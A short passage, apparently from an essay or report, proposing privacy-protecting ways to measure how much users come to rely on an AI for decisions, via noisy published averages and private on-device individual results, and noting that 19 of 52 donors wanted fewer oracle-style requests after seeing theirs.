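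These objections are much stronger against scoring individuals than against publishing averages. A company could report each year what share of its users had begun asking the AI for more decisions, adding enough noise to protect each person. Outside researchers could then check whether a new model had raised the figure. Each person's results could go only to that person, preferably from software on their own device. Individual results may be most useful when shared this way, since 19 of the 52 donors wanted to make fewer oracle-style requests after seeing theirs.
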